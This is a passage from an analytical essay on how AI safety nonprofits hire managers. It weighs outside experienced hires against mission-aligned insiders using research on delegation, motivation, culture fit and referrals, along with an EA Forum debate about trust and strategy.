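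MIT Sloan Management Review's *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* adds that how well performance carries over to a new employer depends on the job as well as the person, because some jobs require much more knowledge of the company than others. Promoting a chief executive from within doesn't guarantee success either. Fortune (2017) reports that new chief executives who have worked closely with their predecessors usually bring only modest gains, mostly in shareholder returns, and cites research that found no average improvement in return on assets.

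Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made a harsher case against outside executives in his 2024 essay "Founder Mode". He had heard Brian Chesky of Airbnb describe following the standard advice for growing companies, which was to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs. It went badly, and other founders in the audience said the same had happened to them. In Graham's view, professional managers learn to tell department heads what to achieve and stay out of how they do it. He argued that some senior hires are very good at impressing their bosses, and that a founder who has agreed not to look into how they work finds this out too late. Graham thought founders should stay involved in the details and talk directly to people several levels down.

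Graham's essay on founder mode is weak evidence about whom to hire. It relies on the recollections of successful founders, who had reasons to blame the people they brought in. There is no count of companies that outside executives rescued or that meddling founders ruined. Graham also admitted that nobody yet knew what founder mode consisted of, and predicted that founders who can't delegate would use it as an excuse. A nonprofit could take seriously his warning against treating departments as sealed boxes and still hire an outside manager, as long as its director monitored the work.

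### How fast a manager can learn the field

Several people in the 2026 interview study thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most non-research roles within weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside relationships take years, sometimes decades, to build. In at least one case, a senior professional with no experience of AI safety took a job dealing with outside institutions, picked up enough context in weeks, and greatly improved the organization's efficiency. One interviewee argued that experienced people stay away because nobody connects them with the field, not because they lack knowledge of it.

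The interviewees did not all agree on how much research background a research manager needs. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without some, and another thought seniority mattered more because the background takes only weeks to learn.

A former head of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, a group that supports people entering the field, commented on the study. This person doubted that anyone could learn enough about the field in weeks without a great deal of individual mentoring, which few organizations provide, or learning materials that do not yet exist. The commenter suggested that people who say otherwise probably have low standards. In the commenter's view, the hard part is understanding how differently people in the field see the world. A newcomer can reduce each view to a few bullet points and feel well informed, a mistake the commenter admitted making. The commenter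 also disclosed having little management experience. At its largest, the group had two part-time leaders, a part-time operations contractor and an intern.

The disagreement is partly about how much a manager needs to know. The interviewees meant enough to follow a meeting, explain the organization to a bank and tell one research programme from another. The expert who told 80,000 Hours that they would trade several years of management experience for strategic judgement wanted something more demanding. The guide's examples of such judgement are drawing up a budget on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive soon, and communicating ideas to important stakeholders.

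An outside manager can quickly learn that the director expects transformative AI within five years, but working out what that means for the budget is harder. The organization might spend its reserves now because money will be less useful later, or keep them for a crisis in which other funders hesitate. It might sign a short lease, or hire people who need no training. An experienced finance director will see the practical consequences of each plan much sooner than a researcher would, but may not know which risks the organization most wants to avoid. Someone who has debated AI timelines for years may know which risks those are, but not practical details such as how long it takes to close an office.

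Bidwell's study offers a rough check on the claim about weeks. Its external hires were mostly experienced people in a business where changing employers is common, yet they took about two years to match the workers the bank had promoted. They were learning about a company rather than a field, and they were presumably useful long before they caught up. Still, the result suggests that a manager who seems at home after six weeks may have a good deal left to learn. Two years is also a long time for an organization that expects AI to transform the world within five years, although an inexperienced insider would need time to learn management too.

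Research on hiring gives some support to employers who want new hires to know the job from the start. In the review by Sackett and colleagues, tests of job knowledge correlated with performance at .40, far more strongly than years of experience did. But about 80% of the studies in this line of research tested people already employed, some of whom may have learned what they knew on the job. For a head of operations, job knowledge would include employment law and cash flow as well as theories about AI.

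How quickly a newcomer learns also depends on whether colleagues have time to teach. 80,000 Hours notes that much of the field's knowledge is unwritten and that busy staff hesitate to spend hours passing it on. Some organizations now run reading and discussion groups for new staff, send them to conferences or pair them with a mentor. This help reduces the disagreement between the two camps, since the sceptical commenter mainly objected that hardly anyone provides it. But it also takes time from the people best able to explain the organization's strategy, who are usually the overworked leaders an outside manager was supposed to relieve.

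For the commenter, the decision depended on what happens after the first job. An accountant with little context may do well while they remain an accountant. If the organization expects to promote the person it hires, it needs someone who already shares its aims and can understand strategy. Otherwise it has to limit that person's prospects and accept the awkwardness, and even then another nonprofit might hire them for a post that doesn't suit them. A supporter of outside managers would reply that people learn an organization's strategy by working there for several years. The interview team noted that nobody in the field has systematically tested whether people hired without much context make worse decisions about the mission, or whether people hired without much commitment do worse professional work.

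## Trust and the delegation of decisions

Without such tests, a director has to decide how much a new manager can do unsupervised, and the insiders' main argument starts from that problem. A chain of shops can judge a regional manager by sales, but an AI safety nonprofit has no such measure. Its director can't tell from the results whether the head of operations made good decisions, and rarely has time to review each one. So the director delegates on trust, hoping that the manager will do roughly what the director would have done with the same information.

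A director can more reasonably delegate decisions to a manager who shares the director's goals. Suppose a grant falls through while the director is travelling, and the head of operations has to freeze either a research post or a popular series of events. A manager who shares the director's goal will ask which of the two does more to reduce the risk from AI. A manager with other priorities may save the events because the events staff report to operations, or because cancelling would be embarrassing. Either manager could write a sensible memo defending the decision, and the director would have trouble telling the motive from it. Insiders conclude that these nonprofits have to rely on shared goals where other organisations rely on supervision.

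This argument is much stronger for some decisions than for others. Payroll needs little trust of this kind, because staff report a missed paycheck the same week. The argument also assumes that leaders can tell who shares their goals, but interviews often fail to show this.

### Shlegeris and the anonymous manager

The fullest public argument about trust and strategy began on 9 July 2022, when a manager using the name anonymousthrowaway 1 wrote on the EA Forum about why organizations in the movement couldn't fill senior operations jobs. The manager had spent about nine years in management and had run teams of more than 20. People had repeatedly encouraged them to apply for jobs such as chief operating officer and chief of staff, but they found many of the jobs unappealing and did not apply.

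Some job advertisements seemed to give a senior hire all the tasks that the existing leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less told the poster that they would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions because they were not technical. The poster thought this unreasonable, partly because a senior manager's reputation depends on whether the organization succeeds. Other interviews felt like tests of whether the poster held the right beliefs.

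The post asked employers to be more relaxed about candidates who disagree with some of the organization's stated beliefs, but it did not defend hiring people who are indifferent to the mission. Its example was an imagined organization that tries to improve government decision-making for the sake of the far future. An expert on large bureaucracies might not accept the arguments about the far future but still want to work there because better decisions would help over the next few decades. Such a person could get on well with officials and press colleagues to show some results within two to five years.

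Readers mostly approved of the post. This worried the manager, who asked for objections. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical AI safety research, replied that he was involved in hiring for senior operations roles and disagreed with much of the post. He had kept quiet because he found that public disagreement annoyed people and achieved little.

Shlegeris agreed that a job made up of chores would be bad, though he had never seen a case as blatant as the one the post described. He thought some candidates were unreasonably opposed to repetitive work. When choosing participants for a training course, he had spoken to about 60 people himself because the choice mattered.

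His main objection was that, in his experience, people who lack the background often have strong opinions about an organization's strategy that make less sense to someone who knows more about its situation. At the time, he was facing decisions such as whether to hire more junior or more senior researchers, who the audience for the research was, and whether to implicitly encourage people to work at weekends. The answers depended on the organization's circumstances and goals. He valued advice from senior people without that background, but had to assess all of it himself, except on really obvious points.

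Shlegeris also argued that longtermist organizations base many decisions on longtermist beliefs, so a manager who rejects those beliefs will systematically disagree with the decisions. An organization that hires such a person needs them to accept "getting overruled a bunch on high level strategy". He would want to make this very clear before hiring anyone, and he suspected that some of the coldness the manager had met came from employers who were afraid of promising too much influence.

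anonymousthrowaway 1 replied at length. Hiring a junior or a senior researcher is a familiar choice in any team, and somebody who has seen several workplaces will know more than most about the effects of weekend work. Nearly every organization thinks its circumstances are unique, the manager wrote, but most successes and failures come down to clear purpose, clear roles and how people work together. If a newcomer lacks background, the organization can bring them in and let them acquire it. An outside adviser would be a poor substitute, having neither the information nor the time to challenge a plan properly.

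The manager was willing to be overruled sometimes, but expected leaders to change their minds sometimes too. If leaders repeatedly overruled a colleague and the two sides never reached a better plan together, the manager would take that as a sign that the leaders were listening badly. A leader with a good argument and a concrete theory of change ought to be able to persuade someone who does not share every premise.

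Before writing this reply, the manager had suggested that one of them worried more about an echo chamber, while the other worried more about an organization that splits or decides badly because its people think too differently. Shlegeris agreed that this was probably the crux of their disagreement. In other words, they disagreed about how much an outside perspective is worth compared with the background a person needs in order to contribute.

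That crux combines missing knowledge, which a newcomer can gain by asking questions, with real disagreement, which more reading won't resolve. Shlegeris's comment raises both worries, and his case for overruling people is stronger when they disagree than when they lack knowledge. The manager's reply deals well with missing knowledge, but less well with a premise that the two sides will still dispute after long discussion.

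A director who rejects nine of a manager's ten proposals may be ignoring good advice, or the nine may rest on an assumption that the organization was founded to oppose. The number of rejections does not show who is at fault. It would be more informative to know whether the director can restate the manager's argument fairly and say what evidence would change the decision.

Another participant in the thread, partly persuaded by the manager's reply, used weekend work to separate the two kinds of expertise. It takes experience to know how much strain weekend work puts on a team, because the effects build up slowly, but how much strain to accept depends on the organization's goals and which sacrifices its leaders will make for them. One person doesn't have to know both, as long as the people involved respect each other's knowledge.

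### A model of delegated decisions

A small model helps separate the effects of a manager's different goals from those of ordinary mistakes. Its numbers are invented, so they do not show how large these effects are in real organizations.

Imagine that each decision is a point on a line, such as how much money to keep in reserve, and that one point would serve the mission best. A manager's choices may miss that point in two ways. They may lean consistently to one side because the manager wants something slightly different, and they may scatter because the manager makes mistakes. Let *b* be the size of the lean and *v* the variance of the mistakes, which is the average squared distance between the manager's choices and their own average. If the damage from a decision grows with the square of its distance from the best point, the expected loss is:

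*b*² + *v*

Squaring the distance makes one large miss worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance. A lean of 1 causes a small loss, and a lean of 3 causes a loss nine times as large.

The next comparison is between a committed but inexperienced insider, who does not lean away from the mission but makes many mistakes, and an outside manager, who makes fewer. On payroll, both want everyone to receive the right amount on time, but on strategy the outside manager leans away from the mission by 3.

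| Who decides | Lean *b* | Variance *v* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider, on payroll or strategy | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Outside manager, on payroll | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Outside manager, on strategy | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Outside manager, on strategy, after leaders correct the lean | 0 | 4 | 4 + *k* |

The outside manager is the better choice whenever *b*² is smaller than the difference between the two variances, which is 9 − 4 = 5. A lean of 2 would still be acceptable, because the outside manager would lose 8 on strategy and the insider would lose 9. So some disagreement about goals is worth tolerating in exchange for fewer mistakes, as the anonymous manager argued. But the lean is squared, so the case for the outside manager weakens quickly as the disagreement grows, which is closer to Shlegeris's view.

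The last row of the table covers leaders who know about the lean and can allow for it. If a finance director always wants larger reserves than the mission calls for, the chief executive can reduce the proposed amount. Reviewing decisions this way takes time, which is represented by *k* in the model. The outside manager then loses 4 + *k*, and beats the insider as long as *k* is less than 5. Shlegeris's habit of assessing all the advice he receives takes time in the same way. For a director who hired a manager because they had no free hours left in the week, *k* may be very high.

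Leaders also have to judge the lean correctly. Suppose they believe an outside manager leans by 3 when the true figure is 1. Without any correction, the loss would be 1 + 4 = 5. If the leaders subtract 3, they push the decision 2 too far the other way, and their excessive suspicion makes a good hire look mediocre by raising the loss to 4 + 4 = 8, plus the cost of the review. anonymousthrowaway 1 described a similar problem among colleagues, who sense that a newcomer threatens the organization's alignment, unconsciously exclude the person, and so cause the division they feared.

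The model understates the risk of giving strategy decisions to outside managers, because it assumes the same low variance for them on strategy as on payroll. A manager who doesn't know the field will make more mistakes about strategy even with perfect motives. If *v* were 10 for those decisions, the outside manager would lose at least 10, and the insider would do better however closely the two agreed about goals. Correcting the outside manager's lean would not reduce that loss. For anyone who doubts that people can learn the field in weeks, this is a bigger worry than the lean, although *v* should fall as the manager learns.

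It also favors insiders, because it assumes they have no lean. An insider may want to protect a friend's project, prefer interesting research to dull administration, or care about their standing in the community. An insider with a lean of 2 and a variance of 9 would lose 13, as much as the outside manager loses on strategy.

The model also puts errors in payroll and strategy on the same scale, although a bad strategy could waste several years and a wrong payslip usually takes an afternoon to fix. It assumes that the leaders know which point on the line is best. If they are wrong, an insider who thinks as they do will repeat their mistake, which is why some people value an outside perspective as a remedy for groupthink.

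### Asking, overruling and letting go

Leaders who hire an outside manager still have to settle who makes each decision. They can hand a decision over completely, ask for advice and decide themselves, or let the manager decide but keep the right to block the result. Dessein (2002) compared these arrangements mathematically for an employee who knows more than the boss but wants something different. He found that the boss does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty.

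Asking the employee is easy and leaves the boss in control, but an employee with different aims has a reason to exaggerate, and a boss who knows this can't take the answer literally. Another invented example shows how much this can matter.

A nonprofit has received a one-off grant, and somebody must decide what share of it to spend on better finance and legal systems. The new head of operations knows the right share exactly but would like to spend 10 percentage points more. The leaders think any share from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be right.

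- If they leave it to the manager, the decision is always 10 points too high, for a loss of 10² = 100.
- If they decide alone, their best choice is 50%, and the average squared error is 100²/12, or about 833.
- If they ask, they might want to hear an exact figure. But the manager would add 10 points to it, the leaders would learn to subtract 10, and the manager would then add more. The most detailed report the leaders can believe is whether the right share is below or above 30%. They then choose 15% or 65%, and the average loss is about 308.

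The figure of 30% comes from the manager's incentives. When the right share is 30%, the manager wants 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so the manager gains nothing by lying. When the right share is lower than 30%, the manager prefers that the leaders choose 15%, and when it is higher, 65%.

Handing over the decision is clearly best here, although the manager is biased. But suppose the leaders already knew that the right share was between 40% and 60%. They would lose only about 33 by choosing 50% without asking anyone, compared with 100 by handing over the decision. The manager's bias is the same in both cases, but the leaders have less to learn in the second.

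Dessein's result helps explain more precisely why Shlegeris and the anonymous manager disagreed. Shlegeris thought he understood his organization's strategic choices much better than a newcomer would, so he had little to gain by delegating them. The manager thought the movement's leaders had weaker grounds for their plans than they admitted and should be less certain. Both could accept the result and still disagree about what to delegate. On employment law or accounting systems, where an outside manager plainly knows more, it favours delegating to that manager even if their priorities differ a little.

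Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. One plausible reason is that a manager who expects a veto will propose whatever seems likely to pass, so the boss loses the benefit of the manager's knowledge, which was the reason for delegating. This counts against giving an outside manager formal authority and then regularly vetoing their decisions. It counts less against Shlegeris's proposal to tell candidates, before they accept the job, that the leaders will decide strategy themselves.

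The example leaves out two advantages that real colleagues have. They make many decisions together, so a head of operations who inflates one budget request will find the next one harder to get through. They can also check some claims, for instance by asking another nonprofit what its accounting software cost. Both make advice more believable, so leaders who use them can safely keep more decisions for themselves than the arithmetic suggests.

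### How much harder believers work

Managers' goals affect what they decide and may also affect how hard they work. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) set out the standard economic argument for this second effect in hospitals, schools, public agencies and nonprofits, where many staff care about the result as well as the pay.

In their model, an employer needs a worker to carry out a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort determines the chance of success, but the employer can't see that effort and can pay a bonus only if the project succeeds. A worker who believes in the mission also gets some satisfaction from success, and chooses effort equal to the bonus plus that satisfaction. When the worker has no attractive alternative and values success less than the employer does, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference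 between how much each of them values success.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 for success and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who personally values success at 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. The employer gets more successes and pays less for each, so Besley and Ghatak conclude that organizations gain by matching people to missions they believe in.

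This supports hiring for commitment, but it can't settle a choice between commitment and experience, because Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able. A worker who cared only about money could easily be the better hire if they were also much better at the job. Besley and Ghatak also describe a drawback of matching. An employer with committed staff has to consider how each change will affect their motivation, so it may reject a financially worthwhile reform. A nonprofit full of insiders might resist a sensible budgeting system for this reason.

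Besley and Ghatak's best evidence about managers comes from hospitals. Other researchers had found that for-profit hospitals use performance bonuses more, relative to salary, to pay managers than nonprofit hospitals do. They offer shared mission as an explanation, which fits this finding, but the hospital figures alone don't show that the nonprofit managers cared more or worked harder.

To measure the effect on effort directly, researchers have to assign people to missions rather than let them choose. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, did this during the 2012 US presidential election. They surveyed students at Middlebury College about their politics, and about two weeks later began inviting them to address and stuff envelopes. Everyone first prepared letters for the college, as a test of ability. Each of the 207 participants was then randomly assigned to the Obama or the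 Romney campaign and spent up to 15 minutes on its letters to independent voters in Ohio. All received $20, and some, chosen at random, also received 50 cents or a dollar for each letter.

| | Average letters, flat pay | Average letters, with payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Working for the party they supported | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Working for the party they opposed | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across both kinds of pay, students who worked for their own side completed 15.63 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.07 completed by students who worked for the other side. Much of the difference came from students who refused to work. Between a quarter and almost half of the mismatched students, depending on their pay, produced nothing, compared with only one matched student. Among those who did some work, the matched students completed about 19% more.

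The 72% figure overstates what an AI safety nonprofit would lose by hiring a typical outside manager. A Democrat stuffing envelopes for Romney is working against a cause they care about. Carpenter and Gong chose an election because it would produce this opposition, which a cancer charity would not. Most outside managers have never thought about efforts to make AI safe and don't oppose them. They are most comparable to the students who cared little about either candidate. Matched students produced about a quarter more than this group (the paper gives both 23% and 27%), and mismatched students produced 43% less than this group. The published version, *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2016), also reports that matching motivates people strongly, especially compared with mismatching.

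On a seven-point political scale, students who placed themselves one point away from their assigned candidate did about as well as those in exact agreement, while a gap of four points reduced output by nearly seven letters. Carpenter and Gong also measured how strongly each student felt by letting them divide $100 between themselves and a campaign. Among matched students, stronger feelings made little difference to output. These results give some support to the anonymous manager's distinction between a candidate who shares the broad aim and one who accepts every belief, although the number of envelopes a person can stuff in 15 minutes may have limited even the most committed students.

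Paying workers per letter recovered about two-thirds of the output lost through mismatching. This would reassure a commercial employer, but it offers little to a nonprofit whose results nobody can count. Paying a head of operations for each event or new hire would produce more events and hires, whether or not they reduced any risk. The finding therefore weakens the case for insiders less than it might seem to, because performance pay, the cheapest substitute for commitment, depends on measurements that AI safety lacks.

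Other experiments also mostly show that a mission increases effort, but their results differ on how closely it has to match a person's own. Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, ran an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian nonprofit, the participants most similar to AI safety staff. At any given rate of pay, they chose higher effort when the project matched their mission, and there were signs that high payments weakened their motivation. In the laboratory experiments of *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, people worked harder when their effort raised money for charity, even if another participant had picked the charity. If the same is true in AI safety nonprofits, a decent cause may motivate an outside manager who would not have chosen it. *What drives motivated agents* found instead that people cared mostly about whether the person they worked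 for shared their mission. A committed newcomer might then lose motivation under a director who seemed to care more about the organization's reputation than its goal.

These experiments all measure effort on small tasks, but effort is seldom the main worry about an experienced manager. Someone who has run a large department for 15 years will probably work hard at a nonprofit too. Shlegeris worried that such a person would work hard on the wrong things, and these experiments can't show how often that happens.

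### Mission drift

A single bad strategic decision does limited damage, but many insiders fear mission drift, a gradual shift of an organization's priorities away from its stated goal. An outside manager might prefer projects that look good in an annual report and hire people who share that preference. After a few years, the nonprofit might be active and solvent but no longer working on the most dangerous risks, even though each step seemed reasonable and no one chose the overall change.

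Besley and Ghatak give some theoretical support to this fear. In one version of their model, the employer can motivate a worker who prefers a different mission by compromising on it. If the employer's and worker's ideal missions are 0 and 1 on a scale, the employer's best choice under their assumptions is 0.5. The worker tries harder and the organization produces more, but its mission moves halfway towards the new employee's. They add that agreement on the mission from the start works better than any compromise, and suggest that promoting insiders may help to preserve the mission. They also quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that one way to change an organization is to recruit professionals whose values suit the people who want the change.

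But in their main account of drift the roles are reversed, and they worry that the person in charge will divert the mission after recruiting committed staff. They recommend a board of trustees as a safeguard. They also discuss donors who offer money on condition that an organization changes what it does. Both dangers exist in AI safety, where founders have great influence and a few funders supply most of the money, so a nonprofit could drift far from its mission without hiring an outside manager.

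The argument counts specifically against outsiders only if four conditions hold. The manager must have different goals, not just a different career background. The job must give the manager enough freedom to act on those goals, through budgets, hiring or the choice of projects. The director and the board must either fail to notice or give in. And an insider in the same post must have been less likely to make the same changes, which is doubtful if a large grant for more fashionable work caused them.

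People also have to agree that the change was for the worse. The bureaucracy expert in the anonymous manager's post would push an organization with very long-term goals to show results within two to five years. The manager presented this as a benefit, because early successes bring allies and money, and early failures reveal bad plans. A colleague who accepted the long-term arguments could see the same push as mission drift. Someone would have to compare the new projects with the organization's theory of change to find out who was right.

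Shlegeris's comment gives no example of an outside manager who drew an organization away from its mission, and the anonymous manager names no organization that an outsider's challenge rescued. Another commenter in the thread, who wanted people at the top to share the organization's ethics and long-term goals, said the downside of hiring otherwise was very long debates about theories of change. Such debates take time, but they are nearly the opposite of drift, since they happen only when colleagues notice that somebody wants to change direction. The historical cases that Besley and Ghatak mention don't provide the missing examples either. In their account of Britain under Margaret Thatcher, it was the government that tried to change the mission of public agencies, and the existing staff lost motivation.

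A convincing case that an outside manager changed a nonprofit's priorities would need a record of those priorities before the manager arrived, the decisions the manager made or influenced, and what funders were asking for at the time. Board minutes and successive budgets would supply most of this. A board worried about an outside candidate can still hire them, start keeping this record on their first day, and keep for itself the power to change the organization's goals. Both precautions would work equally well with an insider.

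## Culture fit and the risk of an inward-looking staff

A simpler precaution against drift is to hire for culture fit, choosing people who already feel like colleagues. This is attractive to a team of 12 that has to agree on something new every week, but if the team hires this way every time, its members may all miss the same mistakes.

### What fit predicts

People who share habits spend less time explaining themselves. A newcomer who takes a blunt written comment as an insult, or hears "I'm about 60% confident" as evasion, slows everyone down until somebody explains the custom. People also tend to like working where they fit. Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson (2005), in *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work*, combined 172 studies of how well people matched their jobs, colleagues, supervisors and organizations. For the match with the organization, which most studies measured by comparing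 values, they found these correlations:

| Outcome | Correlation with fit to the organization |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the organization | .51 |
| Job satisfaction | .44 |
| Trust in managers | .43 |
| Intention to quit | −.35 |
| Actually leaving | −.14 |
| Overall job performance | .07 |

So fit is strongly related to how people feel about their work, but only very weakly to how well they do it. The figure for performance is the same as the one Sackett and colleagues give for years of experience, so an employer who selects for fit instead of years of experience is still using a poor predictor of performance.

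Other reviews are slightly more favorable to hiring for fit. In *The use of person-organization fit in employment decision making*, Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006) put the correlation between fit and performance at .15, still far below the .42 for structured interviews. They argued that employers who select staff by fit should hold it to the same standards as any other hiring test. In *A quantitative review of the relationship between person–organization fit and behavioral outcomes*, Hoffman and Woehr found weak to moderate links between fit and both performance and turnover, depending on how researchers had measured fit.

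What people have in common also matters. In Kristof-Brown and colleagues' analysis, job satisfaction correlated .51 with shared values, .31 with shared goals and only .08 with a matching personality, though few studies covered goals or personality. This gives some support for hiring people who share the mission, but hardly any for hiring people with the same temperament.

Fit may also make colleagues look more helpful than they are. The correlation between an employee's fit and willingness to help beyond the job description was .45 when the same person rated both, but .06 when a different person rated each. The second figure comes from only three studies, but a director who says that the staff who fit in best are also the most helpful should probably ask someone else how helpful they are.

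Employers nevertheless give fit a great deal of weight, and its correlation with a recruiter's intention to hire was .61. Researchers can measure fit by asking people for their impression of it, or by comparing separate descriptions of the candidate and the organization. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that impressions of fit correlated with job offers at .50, while the comparisons correlated at .03. Interviewers who think they are detecting shared values may be responding to something else.

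Lauren Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) draws on interviews with 120 people who hired for elite American law firms, investment banks and consultancies. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage, and by fit they largely meant similar leisure pursuits, background and self-presentation. Interviewers warmed to candidates whose company they would enjoy on a long trip. These candidates had already passed a CV screening, so the interviewers weren't ignoring ability altogether, and Rivera did not test whether the people they chose performed worse. At an AI safety nonprofit, the shared pastime might be reading the same blog or playing the same board game, and interviewers could easily mistake it for concern about AI.

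Most research on fit also leaves out the main thing an outside manager offers, which is skills the existing staff lack. QIC-WD's *Employee Fit*, a guide for the child welfare workforce, distinguishes people who resemble their colleagues from people who fill a gap, for instance by bringing a skill that nobody else has. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found only one study of whether a person's abilities filled such a gap in an organization, which was not enough to analyse. A finance director who is the only person in the office interested in audits may therefore be a poor match by the usual measures even though the organization needs someone like that.

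### Start-ups that hired for fit

Those studies follow individuals, but a nonprofit also needs to know what happens to a whole organization that hires this way. The best-known evidence comes from Silicon Valley, where Baron, Burton and Hannan, in *The Road Taken* (1996), used interviews and records from 100 young technology firms to work out how founders had imagined the relationship between company and staff. The project later covered 167 firms. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts*, the researchers sorted the founders' ideas by what would attach employees to the firm, how the firm would coordinate their work, and what it would look for when hiring. They found five common combinations, or blueprints.

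Founders with a "commitment" blueprint wanted employees to feel like part of a family, relied on shared norms to keep work on track, and hired for fit. Founders with a "star" blueprint looked for exceptional people and gave them freedom, while those with an "engineering" blueprint looked for people with the skills for a particular task. Founders with the other two blueprints relied on formal procedures or on close supervision by the boss.

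In a 2002 summary of the project, Baron and Hannan reported that the commitment firms were the least likely to fail and the most likely to reach a stock market listing. After listing, however, their market value grew more slowly than the star firms'. One explanation is that a close-knit staff helps a firm survive its first years but adapts more slowly later, when the firm needs people unlike its founders. Another is that investors may have valued the commitment firms more accurately at the start, leaving less room for growth. Only a small minority of the firms had the commitment blueprint, so a few companies could have shaped the result.

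Burton and O'Reilly likewise found that start-ups with high-commitment personnel practices and leaders who professed matching values failed less often and went public more often. The practices and the values strengthened each other's effect. Burton belonged to the original research team, so this may not be independent evidence. Founders also chose their own blueprints, so those who hired for fit may have been better founders in other ways.

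The evidence from commitment firms may apply only partly to an AI safety nonprofit. Survival is a poor measure of success for an organization that exists to reduce a risk, because a devoted staff could keep it going long after its work stopped being useful. The firms' employees were also attached to their company and to each other, which is different from putting a mission first.

In a later analysis, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) compared the effects of two changes in similar young firms, replacing the founding chief executive with an outsider and changing the founders' blueprint. Stanford GSB (2007) reports that an outside chief executive did not significantly raise the risk of failure, although share prices grew more slowly for a time. Changing the blueprint did more damage. If nonprofits are similar, hiring an outside chief executive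 is less dangerous than suddenly changing how the organization hires and manages everyone else, which an insider could also do.

### How AI safety nonprofits find people

Hiring for fit narrows the field at the interview, but much of the narrowing happens before anyone applies. Gáspár wouldn't be surprised if 30% to 50% of paid roles in the movement never went through an open hiring round. Employers may ask their contacts for a few names, start paying a volunteer, or give a small contract to someone they met at a conference and keep that person on. Some people raise money for their own projects, so no employer chooses between candidates.

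Conor Barnes, who wrote up the survey of 38 hiring managers, agreed in the comments but thought the share depended heavily on rank. Barnes estimated that more than 80% of senior hires and about 20% of junior ones happen without a public posting. Both Gáspár's figures and Barnes's are informed guesses about EA as a whole, since nobody has counted. The two sets are not independent, because Barnes was replying to Gáspár.

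The 2026 interviews with operations, finance and hiring staff show the same pattern. Four interviewees said personal connections were their most common hiring channel, and all but one of the others implied it. They had approached someone they already knew, taken a departing colleague's recommendation, or followed up with someone they had met at a conference. Several had tried open hiring rounds, but these drew few applicants or people who knew too little about the field.

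Organizations also fill posts from inside. Some recruit research managers from past fellowship cohorts, and researchers take on management because no outside candidate is available. Leaders of young organizations do the operations work themselves and put off hiring. One leader of a small, established research organization said that hiring was not among its main problems, since a referral had recently solved its latest hiring problem. The interviewers pointed out that organizations with contacts good enough to hire this way may not notice a shortage of candidates.

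There are sensible reasons to hire through contacts. Asking a trusted colleague for three names takes much less effort than an open round, which at these organizations may involve several interviews, paid work tests and a trial lasting days. Gáspár mentions one established organization that flew its top two candidates in to work alongside the team for a week, partly to see how they got on with everyone. Employers go to this trouble because they badly want to avoid firing anyone, which can worry funders as well as staff.

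Research in other industries has found benefits from hiring through employee referrals. Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015) studied nine large firms that ran call centres, trucking fleets or technology businesses. Workers referred by employees were much less likely to quit. On most measures they were about as productive as other workers, though referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred technology workers produced more patents. The firms gained mainly because they lost fewer people and spent less on recruiting. The bank Bidwell studied also did better with hires recommended by employees than with those supplied by search firms.

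Referrals narrow the pool because people recommend others like themselves. In a recruitment experiment in Malawi, published by Beaman, Keleher and Magruder in 2018, men referred few women when they could name anyone, even though they were able to find qualified women when the researchers asked for a woman. An AI safety director who asks friends for "someone good at operations" will probably hear the names of other insiders. The same friends might suggest different people if asked for someone who has run a charity's finances and has never been to an EA conference.

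The present system is particularly bad at reaching outside managers. Peter Drotos, a hardware specialist trying to move into the field, wrote in a comment on Gáspár's post that headhunters in the hardware industry approach experienced people every week. When these people hear that AI safety needs them, they ask where to apply, and somebody sends them to the 80,000 Hours job board. If Barnes is roughly right, most of the senior jobs will never appear there.

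### Unchallenged assumptions

The best-known criticism of hiring for similarity is Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020). Cremer wrote about EA in general, drawing on five years in the movement. She accepted that people who agree work together more smoothly, and that nobody could get much done if they had to keep defending the scientific method to their colleagues. But she argued that a group with very uncertain goals depends on noticing its mistakes, and that agreement makes this harder.

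She argues that leaders create a loop by hiring and funding people who think as they do. As this type becomes more recognizable, more people of that type apply, while those who don't fit leave or never join. Everyone then shares some assumptions without recognizing them as assumptions. Members can safely dispute details, but anyone who questions something basic risks looking as if they haven't understood it. The leaders therefore hear little serious criticism and go on hiring as before.

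As evidence, Cremer compared surveys of EA members with a survey of philosophers. In 2019, 81% of the members favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23% of the philosophers. She acknowledged that the members might be right, and that the data could not show how alike they were in other ways. A commenter thought the gap unsurprising, since people who believe that results matter most are the most likely to join a movement devoted to improving them. Similarly, nearly everyone at AI safety nonprofits takes AI risk seriously because people unconcerned about it have no reason to apply, so agreement on that point is weak evidence of groupthink. It would be more worrying if they also agreed about which policies will work.

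Some replies defended similarity itself. One commenter saw the movement as an interest group for the future, which could reasonably favour efficiency, whereas people deciding humanity's future would need to be far more diverse. Another thought it wise to start with a tight group and open it gradually, because a loose group can't easily become focused later. A third compared the movement to a young start-up, for which being slow is more dangerous than being wrong about a few things. This argument will persuade someone who expects an AI catastrophe soon, but it applies to young organizations. AI safety nonprofits that are doubling in size have reached the point where even its supporters would accept a more varied staff.

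Others in the thread shared her worry. One suspected that value alignment was "a back door for just hiring whoever reminds the hiring manager of themselves".

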